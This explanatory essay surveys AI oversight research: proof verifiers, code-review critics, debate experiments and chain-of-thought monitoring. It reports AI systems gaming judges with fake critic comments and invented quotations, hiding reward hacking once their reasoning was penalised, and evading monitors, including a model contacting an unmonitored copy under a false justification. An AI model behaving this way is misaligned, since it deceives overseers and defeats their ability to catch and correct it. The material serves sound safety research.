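The verifier now loses its reward if it invents a flaw, even when its score is right. The average rating of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in scoring proofs did not change. The model that rated the reports had also supplied the reward, so some of the improvement could come from the verifier learning to exploit that model's weaknesses.

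This second check also let Shao and colleagues label new proofs without experts, because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. They ran the verifier many times on each proof, then ran the second check repeatedly on every reported problem and used the votes to decide whether it was real. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no run produced a confirmed problem, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

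The finished model writes proofs and criticises them. At first, the proof writer tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded it for assessing its own proofs accurately as well as for writing good ones. For difficult contest problems, the model revised its proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it reached a limit of 16 rounds. Experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. The experts' grades are better evidence than the 64 passes because repeating a check doesn't catch a flaw that the verifier always misses.

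### Code review in 2026

Results for code review are less encouraging, though they vary between benchmarks. None of the eight models in *SWE-PRBench* (2026) found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), recall ranged from 34% to 63%. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared several review agents against 1,505 reference comments and found the same trade-off that McAleese and colleagues had described. Two versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 23–29% of the issues in the reference comments, but only 7–8% of their comments matched one. OpenAI's Codex found 5% of the issues, and 28% of its comments matched. The match rates may understate how many comments were valid, because a comment about a real bug would count as a false alarm if the bug was not in the reference comments.

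Developers also reject many automated review comments. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 comments by the review tool CodeRabbit. The reasons included false alarms, but also redundant suggestions and unwanted changes.

Pan and colleagues tested whether AI models could provide the second check that worked for proofs. They collected 1,199 code review comments, 435 of them false. They made most of the false comments by altering real ones: reversing a claim, changing the name of a piece of code, or attaching the comment to the wrong place. The models could search the surrounding code before judging a comment. General-purpose models recognised only 2–21% of the false comments in the test set, with Claude Opus 5 at 12%. A smaller model trained for the task recognised 38%, while still accepting 99% of the true comments.

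The altered comments may not resemble mistakes that a critic would make. But the models mostly erred by accepting false comments. Each accepted at least 85% of the comments, although only 64% were true. An overseer who relied on such a model would accept most of the flaws the critic invented. The second check probably works better for proofs partly because a contest proof contains nearly everything needed to judge an objection. An objection to a patch may depend on code elsewhere in the project, and the models Pan and colleagues compared were least accurate on the largest project in the test, which has about ten million lines.

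## Whether debate works through argument or through objection

A debate gives the judge both a defence of an answer and an attack on it, so either could be the cause when a debate improves the judge's verdicts. Researchers can find out which by removing one part at a time.

Elasky and colleagues did this with a format called proposer-critic debate. The proposer writes a solution to a problem, and the critic reads it and decides whether to agree, so neither model has to argue for something it thinks is false. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the full problem and solution, so the critic can't help merely by quoting text the judge lacks.

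The experiment used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Three pairs worked on 976 competitive programming problems, and two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. For each verdict,

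F1 = 2 × times the judge gave the verdict rightly / (times the judge gave it + times it was the right one),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Take the overseer who reviewed 80 correct patches and 20 faulty ones, accepting 72 of the correct and 6 of the faulty. The F1 for "correct" is 2 × 72 / (78 + 80) = 0.91, and for "faulty" it is 2 × 14 / (22 + 20) = 0.67, so macro-F1 is 0.79. Approving every patch would be right 80% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

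The same researchers published scores for all four formats in a follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026).

| Debater / judge | Task | Answer alone | Answer and defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
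| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The "answer and defence" column is open consultancy. Debate beat it by 14 to 16 points on the first three pairs and made no significant difference on the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7 points with simpler judge instructions. The original instructions, to distrust the proposer's defence and look for a counterexample, led the judge to reject correct answers when there was no critic. About half of this pair's original gain therefore came from instructions that made the judge less accurate in open consultancy.

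A single critique did as well as a full debate. On the three pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict in both formats 94–99% of the time. Adding more justification helped less than adding a critic. When two consultants independently solved each problem and defended their answers, the larger Qwen judge scored 0.72, compared with 0.70 for one consultant.

Most of the improvement over consultancy came from rejecting wrong answers. With Gemini, for example, false acceptances fell from 18% to 8% of all answers, while rejections of correct answers were rare in both formats. Critics also helped by agreeing with the proposer, which is closer to giving a second opinion than to objecting. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it rejected correct answers in 21% of all cases, and adding one critique cut this to below 1%.

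The follow-up post adds three pairs on competition mathematics, where reading the proposer's defence lowered the judges' scores from 0.64 to 0.54, from 0.75 to 0.68, and from 0.63 to 0.54. For the gpt-oss pair, debate beat consultancy by six points but did no better than showing the judge the answer alone. Part of debate's measured advantage over consultancy can therefore come from undoing the harm of a one-sided defence. Only the larger Qwen judge did clearly better with a critique than with the answer alone.

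### When a judge can use a critique

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic classifies answers as correct or wrong better than the judge does alone. In the two pairs where debate failed, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than one point better. A more obvious measure is how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them. This was positive for all five pairs, so it didn't predict which would benefit.

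A further test supports this condition. Replacing the larger Qwen pair's judge with a model as large as the critic shrank debate's gain over consultancy from 14 points to 3. Debate scores barely changed, but without a critic the stronger judge did much better than the original judge.

The second condition is that the judge checks the objection instead of taking it on trust. The researchers had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking, for example by tracing the code. In the three successful pairs, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the sampled verdicts that followed a debate or a single critique. Judges in the other two pairs checked less often when a critic was involved.

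| Judge | After consultancy | After full debate | After one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

One programming problem asks for a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n. The judge from the larger Qwen pair, working alone, retraced the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. The critic then pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge worked through a case with three points, found that the sizes add up to at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and saw that the program would accept an impossible request for a total of 3.

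In another problem, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that the program failed when n = 0. The judge drew up a table of test cases that appeared to verify the program, but the table relied on a special rule for n = 0 that the program did not contain. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence, even though the critic had identified the exact input to check.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. Both pairs that failed met neither condition, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. Successful judges also scored within three points of their critics, as they would have if they had simply copied the critics' answers. The follow-up post reports that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when its critic was right and 0.47 when its critic was wrong, and suggests that judges may be "just rubber stamping". The questions that critics get wrong are probably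 harder, which would explain some of the drop. Still, a judge can write out a check and accept the critic's mistake anyway.

A debate researcher commenting on the post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, but plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 percentage points on the three successful pairs, so the choice of measure does not explain the result. The researcher also objected that a critic free to agree is really part of a grading system. This objection is fair, and the authors accept that their format is collaborative. A critic with no stake in the verdict has little incentive to mislead the judge, but training can create one.

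### Training a proposer against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is training from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both proposer and critic on competition-style maths problems, and rewarded each role for winning. The proposer writes a solution, the critic writes a short critique, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer's reward is the share of votes it wins and the critic's is the remaining share, so six votes out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

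Training never changed the judge, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The proposer began slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded the proposer for matching them.

Peak accuracy on problems held back from training was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% with rewards based on the correct answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The critic's two-point gain is small, and the paper notes that its statistics overstate the certainty of this gain because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

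The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer to use. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak.

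The proposer trained without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. One wrong solution included the lines "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." Bob was the critic's name in the experiment, but no critic had read the solution, so the model had in effect faked the result of a search for errors. The judge accepted its answer. The proposer did not develop this habit when it was trained with a real critic.

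The researchers also had the proposer write short numbered steps to make its argument easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to reward hacking sooner. In this setting, adding an opponent helped, but using numbered steps or a second solution did not. The researchers did not analyse these failures in detail.

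The judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning, which made the critic's job harder than necessary. Even after the critic exposed a wrong step, the judge might still have to solve the problem. The researchers suggest that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

### Critics that exploit the judge

In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The DeepMind team fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. At 150 words, critics became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. A drawback of word limits is that some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

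One set of instructions described the critic as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding earned no reward. In some late critiques, it identified steps that the proposer had skipped. In others, it objected that a problem did not specify whether its numbers were real or complex, which won a few votes but rarely a majority.

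The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to invent quotations from the proposer's solution and to claim falsely that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed.

A separate experiment used the correct answers to reward the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. A critic may therefore recognize a wrong answer and still struggle to persuade a weaker judge. The team suggests that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

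*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) gives even clearer evidence of critics exploiting the judge. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the longer of their two formats, the proposer gave a solution, the critic responded, the proposer replied, and the critic had the last word.

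The critic learned to attack every solution harshly, calling it incomplete or "not sufficient as a proof". In the longer format, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then declare the solution wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions. The same thing happened, but more slowly, when the judge was as large as the debaters.

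The proposer's accuracy still rose, to a level between those reached with consultancy and with training on correct answers. That can happen as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. A developer might tolerate a judge this unreliable if the only goal is a better proposer, but couldn't rely on its verdicts.

Wells and colleagues describe these results as signs of life. They report results from one random seed, put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, and lacked some important comparisons. The DeepMind team says the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning. The two studies also used different judges and different limits on critiques, so they don't show that word limits alone would have prevented the harsh critiques.

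### Whether the critic needs training

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment studied these effects with fewer resources by leaving the models unchanged and selecting among many samples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and a weaker judge scored the results. Picking the highest-scoring of n solutions imitates a proposer trained to win, and picking the critique that lowers the score most imitates a trained critic. Increasing n increases the pressure to win.

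The study covers 28 problems in programming, ARC puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the proposer win more often but give fewer correct answers. Adding one ordinary critique reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critique added almost nothing on average.

However, the DeepMind team found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic worked no better than no critic, so training the critic may be necessary. The most likely reason for the difference is that choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions gives the proposer little opportunity to exploit a critic's blind spots, whereas in a long training run it can learn to exploit them on every problem. Gould and colleagues also say that their problems may have been too easy to show the value of a stronger critic.

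In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy considerably, while choosing the strongest critique added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. A single critique is a noisy test of a solution, so an overseer who can get several may do better to average their scores than to look for the most persuasive one.

Results also varied between problems. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critics helped because they could calculate a case in which the program failed. One of these programs used a formula for the average number of random steps it takes to visit every point of a tree. After a weak critique, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critic used the example of a tree with a centre point and two neighbours, claiming that the true average was 4 while the formula gave 6. The judge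 then lowered its estimate to zero.

Gould and colleagues count this as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail on that input. But the true average is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and then four more on average to reach the other. The critic gave the wrong value for the right input, and the judge, which had to answer with a single word, was completely convinced. A judge that could run the program and simulate the walk would have needed only the input from the critic.

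### When a rebuttal helps

The studies seem to conflict over whether the proposer should get to reply. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from rebuttals when judges labelled existing answers. In preliminary training runs with its standard judge, the DeepMind team also saw no benefit from them. With the weakened judge, however, a rebuttal kept verdicts reliable for longer and raised the proposer's accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge and a critique. Gould and colleagues found that rebuttals helped on programming problems and ARC puzzles but reduced accuracy on Lean proofs.

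Most of this makes sense if the value of a rebuttal depends on how often objections are false and whether the judge can recognise a false one. Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win. They raised false objections to correct solutions in less than 2% of cases on the logic puzzles and between 3% and 11% on code. The successful judges also did much of their own checking, so there was little left for a reply to correct.

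The critic facing DeepMind's weakened judge routinely bluffed, and the judge could do little to catch it. If a critic invents a quotation, the proposer can point out that the line isn't in its solution. Gould and colleagues told critics not to concede, so the critics had to attack even correct solutions. The judge in that study also gave its verdict without reasoning first. In these cases the rebuttal helps mainly by showing what is wrong with the critique, and less by adding support for the answer.

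This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by changing only the rate of false objections. The rebuttals in DeepMind's experiment were not especially careful either. The proposer learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic, although the judge did return to the mathematical details. On the Lean proofs, rebuttals made the proposer win more often while its accuracy fell, which suggests that the judge accepted defences of bad proofs. The proposer also cannot answer an accusation made after its last turn. In Wells and colleagues' longer format, it could respond to the first critique, but the critic waited until the end to attack.

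### What a critic needs from the task

For code, maths and logic problems with known answers, these experiments favour spending extra effort on an independent critique before asking the proposer for a longer defence. They also show that rewarding the critic for winning can corrupt it, and that a weak judge may then need to hear a reply. All four studies use tasks where an objection can be definite, such as a program failing on some input or a calculation giving the wrong number.

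The results of an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako are hard to interpret because the standard for a correct solution was unclear. The experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. After a debate, judges accepted 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to faults in the benchmark, and AI reviewers flagged problems in 646 of the tasks. One test required a program to produce three files with the same name in the same place, which no file system allows. Both debaters' programs gave the files different names. The judge approved them, and the benchmark counted those approvals as false acceptances.

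## Reviewing a model's written reasoning

Suppose the payment patch comes with ten pages of reasoning that the model wrote while working on it. The overseer can follow the argument and approve the patch because the argument looks sound, or search the pages for a line like "the tests only use one server, so I can ignore the other case" and inspect the code if one turns up.

The argument is a good reason to approve the patch only if it faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. If the model really chose its design because it would pass the shop's tests, the overseer learns little from ten pages about reliability. A complete proof is the exception, because the overseer can check it regardless of how the model found it.

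Scanning the reasoning for misbehaviour requires only monitorability, meaning that a reader can detect misbehaviour from the text. The line about ignoring the other case is worth following up even if the model made up everything else on the ten pages. The overseer can then test the patch with two servers, so the line doesn't have to be conclusive. Some alarms will be false, since a model can consider a shortcut and decide against it.

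*CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, describes an early success in which a model's chain of thought showed that it was reward hacking on a task to fix a small code repository. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said that its monitoring of their reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running.

### How researchers test faithfulness

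*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

A model may settle on an answer and then write reasons for it. To detect this, experimenters ask the same question with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the hint makes the model switch to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues were using hints like this by 2023. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) summarises work from 2023 to 2025, which found that models left out things that had influenced them, rationalised decisions afterwards, and failed to mention reward hacks.

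A model may also need to write something to reach its answer, even if the words don't describe its computation. Experimenters test for this by deleting or altering steps. Suppose a solution relies on 7 × 13 = 91, and they change 91 to 81. If the final answer stays the same, the model was probably not using that step as written. But it might also have corrected the error without writing the correction, so one unchanged answer is weak evidence that the step was unused.

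Finally, a model could hide meaning in its choice of words. To test for this, the experimenters reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording carried information that an ordinary reader couldn't see.

Passing the hint test is limited evidence of faithfulness because the experimenter chose the influence and knew what to look for. A model that reports the professor's opinion may still omit other influences on its answer. The test can also make a monitor look better than it is. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues report that a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint had changed, but a simple rule using only the final answers did equally well. Seven analyses of the model's internal workings failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind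 the change, so it remained unknown whether the reasoning was faithful.

Recent models still fail such tests. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes health questions on which a patient's stated opinion shifted the model's answers, while its reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers mentioned such influences more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A final answer can therefore reveal an influence more clearly than the reasoning behind it.

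### Faithful reasoning can still be wrong

An overseer who reads reasoning as a justification also has to recognise when it is unsound. Li, Ma and colleagues tested whether three AI judges could do this, using three models' analyses of possible security flaws in code. The judges saw the code, the model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. For one of the three models, the judges' majority verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time.

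The judges were much too lenient, labelling only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect across the three models. When stricter instructions required them to quote the code for each condition of a flaw, they accepted almost nothing.

In one case, a model wrongly reported that a program could write past the end of its allotted memory. It argued that the function measuring a piece of text would stop early at a null character, which marks the end of a text in C, so the program would reserve too little space. But the functions that copy the text stop at the same character, so the space is sufficient. The judges all accepted the analysis, while two human reviewers rejected it. The humans agreed with each other moderately well on the same material, so the judges had enough information and failed to use it.

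This failure doesn't depend on whether the reasoning was faithful. The written argument about the null character may well reflect how the model reached its conclusion. An overseer can rely on such an argument as the model's real grounds only if it is faithful, but knowing that it is faithful helps little if the overseer can't follow it.

### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI tests its models with a suite that Guan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* in December 2025. One AI model performs a task, and a second, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The experimenters know the right answer. The questions are of three kinds:

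- **Intervention:** Did a change to the task, such as an added hint, influence the model's answer?
- **Process:** Which steps did the model take? For example, the task might be a maths problem that only certain theorems can solve.
- **Outcome:** Does the output have some property that the experimenters can measure, such as cheating on a coding test?

The experimenters also vary what the monitor can see. A reasoning-only monitor reads the task and the chain of thought. An action-only monitor sees the model's outputs and its use of tools, such as commands it runs on a computer. A full-context monitor sees everything.

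The score, called g-mean², combines recall with the false alarm rate:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false alarm rate).

A monitor that catches 70% of the cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest work scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Flagging everything or nothing scores 0, and flipping a coin scores 0.25.

Tests that change something about the model's situation need to correct for behaviour that would have occurred anyway. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) uses the same score to compare a model trained with a flawed reward to one trained normally. On coding problems, one model cheated 67% of the time after the flawed training and 15% after normal training. The flawed reward therefore accounts for (0.67 − 0.15) / 0.67, or 78%, of its cheating, so a monitor that flags 78% of the cheating gets full credit for recall.

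OpenAI found that monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better on its suite than monitors limited to actions and final outputs, and that they generally improved further when the reasoning was longer. The size of the gain depends on the misbehaviour. The commands a model ran show whether it deleted a database, but a model that deliberately does badly on a test may act the same as one that did its best, so the monitor needs evidence of intent. In a separate set of sabotage tests, monitors that saw the model's actions did significantly better than monitors that saw only its reasoning.

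### Five conditions and the two uses

Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for monitoring a chain of thought to detect misbehaviour. Most of these conditions are also relevant to whether the reasoning can serve as a justification.

| Condition | What can break it | Reading as a justification | Scanning for misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has to write its reasoning to solve complex problems | It learns to reason without words | Needed | Needed |
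| People can read the text | It drifts into compressed shorthand | Needed throughout | Needed where misbehaviour would show |
| The text is faithful | The model invents reasons afterwards or hides its meaning | Needed throughout | Needed only about misbehaviour |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is weak, or colludes with the model | Not needed | Needed |
| The reasoning helps more than actions alone | The text becomes uninformative, or action monitors improve | Not needed | Needed to make the effort worthwhile |

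The first condition matters for both uses, for different reasons. If a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the reasons it does write down may have been added afterwards, which would make them a poor justification. The model can also plan misbehaviour without writing the plan down, so someone scanning the text could miss it. Researchers have built experimental models that reason in internal numerical states instead of text, and developers have a commercial incentive to adopt such designs because they could be more efficient. Davies and Bearman therefore want qualified outsiders to see details of a model's design as well as its unedited reasoning.

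Access to the unedited text also matters because developers often release only a summary of it. Li, Ma and colleagues point out that a summary can remove hesitation and changes of mind, making the argument look more coherent than it was. This could make an overseer who reads the summary as a justification more confident without good reason, and the summary could also omit the one sentence that would have revealed misbehaviour to an overseer looking for it.

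Davies and Bearman propose tracking readability with an AI grader, calibrated against people, that scores the text from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). An average score is useful when the text serves as a justification, because the reader has to follow all of it. It is less useful for detecting misbehaviour, which may appear in a single sentence of otherwise unreadable text, or not appear at all in text that is easy to read.

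Faithfulness is too strict a general requirement for monitoring. Li, Ma and colleagues argue that evidence that a model's reasoning is faithful doesn't show that it is monitorable, or vice versa, and that researchers should test the two separately. A model's written reasoning could misstate how it chose a medical treatment but openly reveal how it will cheat on a coding test. Still, Davies and Bearman are right that faithfulness and monitorability often fail together, because false, innocent explanations of a model's actions also mislead the monitor.

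The last two conditions have counterparts for an overseer who wants a justification. This overseer needs a judge that rejects bad arguments, rather than a monitor that catches harm. The judge also has to reach better verdicts with the reasoning than with the answer alone, and the experiments on one-sided explanation suggest that it often doesn't.

Davies and Bearman also audited what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish. All three fully report how much reading a model's reasoning adds to watching its actions, but only partly report on the other four conditions. The companies also use different tests, so their results are hard to compare.

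### Why penalising the reasoning hides misconduct

A developer who finds cheating in a model's reasoning might be tempted to penalise it during training. Suppose honest work passes the tests 40% of the time, for an average reward of 0.4, while cheating always passes and gets a reward of 1. If the developer subtracts 0.8 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the reward for open cheating falls to 0.2, below the average for honest work, but cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention still gets 1.

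Penalizing a model for writing about cheating can train it to cheat without mentioning it, if it sometimes does so already. The tests still reward cheating, so the model keeps cheating but stops writing about it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

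Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), adds that features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If hacks increased by the same proportion, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number of hacks that were not silent would have fallen from 89 to 80, so an overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

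This was a small run and not part of any model Google released. But in a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that such accidents mislead developers about their models. Developers might mistake bad behaviour for an honest error because the reasoning looks innocent. If they then use the affected model's reasoning to start training a new one, the new model could inherit some of the concealment. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's risk report relies little on monitoring of reasoning, which limits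 how much the accidents undermine its conclusions.

### Concealment without a penalty on the reasoning

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully protect it from the effects of training. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports toy experiments that penalised models only for what they wrote in their final output. Models penalised for mentioning a certain kind of cheating in that output also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

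Yan and Hewitt went further and did not penalise the models for anything they mentioned. They rewarded three models for the wrong behaviour on three tasks. The first task was to answer within a word limit, but they rewarded answers that exceeded it. The second was to compare two equally good responses fairly, but they rewarded the models for favouring whichever came from Google's Gemini. The third was to write working code, but they rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others.

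The models learned to do what earned the reward, and on the first two tasks they did so at least 93% of the time. Yet a monitor reading their reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating on average. In the word-limit task, a model could write three times the permitted length after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit.

The likely explanation is that models mostly write about what the prompt asks, and training can change what they do without changing what they discuss. A monitor may therefore have no secret plan to find. These rewards were unusually perverse, since the coding reward gave nothing for a correct program. A more typical flawed test also rewards correct work, so the effect could be weaker in ordinary training.

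Developers often penalise a model during training for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, adding such a penalty led a model to cheat while its reasoning described solving the problem properly.

*Why do models task game* describes DeepSeek v4 Pro using rough calculations and excuses to persuade itself that it might have succeeded at a task. When such a model then misrepresents its work, its reasoning often contains no planned deception. A reviewer looking for a confession would miss the misrepresentation, but might catch it by checking the calculations. Reading the reasoning as an argument helps here, as long as the reviewer is trying to refute it.

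### GPT-6 Astra and other recent models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. Reasoning-only and full-context monitors both did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Action-only monitors did better on Astra, partly because its final answers included more about what had influenced them. In one sabotage task, they did better only because Astra hid its violation more clumsily.

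Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less. Its reasoning is shorter, more often nearly empty, and tends to omit the evidence a monitor needs. On several tests the gap largely closed when Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote equally long reasoning, but on others it remained. Astra also sometimes used milder words. When a coding task could be passed only by cheating, it often described its workaround as ordinary code reorganisation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the rules.

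Astra could also complete a far wider range of tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text. Results from the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models ordinary questions with instructions for writing their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra's reasoning was about something unrelated to the question, as instructed, and it still answered correctly.

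This ability doesn't mean that Astra conceals its reasoning when nobody asks it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside unrelated text. The risk may therefore be largely limited to misbehaviour simple enough to do without written reasoning, but the range of such misbehaviour is growing. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly. It is also quite confident that changes to the model's design did not cause the increase in control, and is still investigating the cause.

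OpenAI decided to release Astra mainly because it behaves better. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. If that monitor relied partly on the models' written reasoning, as OpenAI's production monitor does, some of the difference could be due to misbehaviour by Astra that it missed. Missed misbehaviour probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since many serious violations are visible in a model's actions.

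The other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its reasoning slightly better than an earlier version. Google called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models but still legible, and found that it controls its reasoning no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro itself controls its reasoning unusually well, which makes the comparison less reassuring, and that nobody noticed this at its release because the test did not yet exist.

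### When a monitor accepts an excuse

OpenAI also told Astra to carry out a hidden act of sabotage during a normal coding task, then removed that instruction from the record shown to the monitors. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that saw only the reasoning, but it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that was built for the test and saw the full record. OpenAI's production system was less reliable at recognising the sabotage as urgent enough to alert the company's security team.

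In one of the rare cases that got past the specialised monitor, Astra sent a request to an unmonitored copy of a model, described this as a permitted, limited test, and continued with its legitimate work. The monitor detected the request but did not rate it suspicious enough to flag. It had in effect switched from scanning for misbehaviour to accepting a justification.

Innocent-looking reasoning exposes a serious weakness in monitoring because any useful monitor has to accept some innocent explanations. Programmers do run limited tests, for example, and a monitor that flagged every one would produce too many false alarms. The danger is greatest when an action is ambiguous and the monitor has to rely on the reasoning to judge it. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in these cases, when the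 reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

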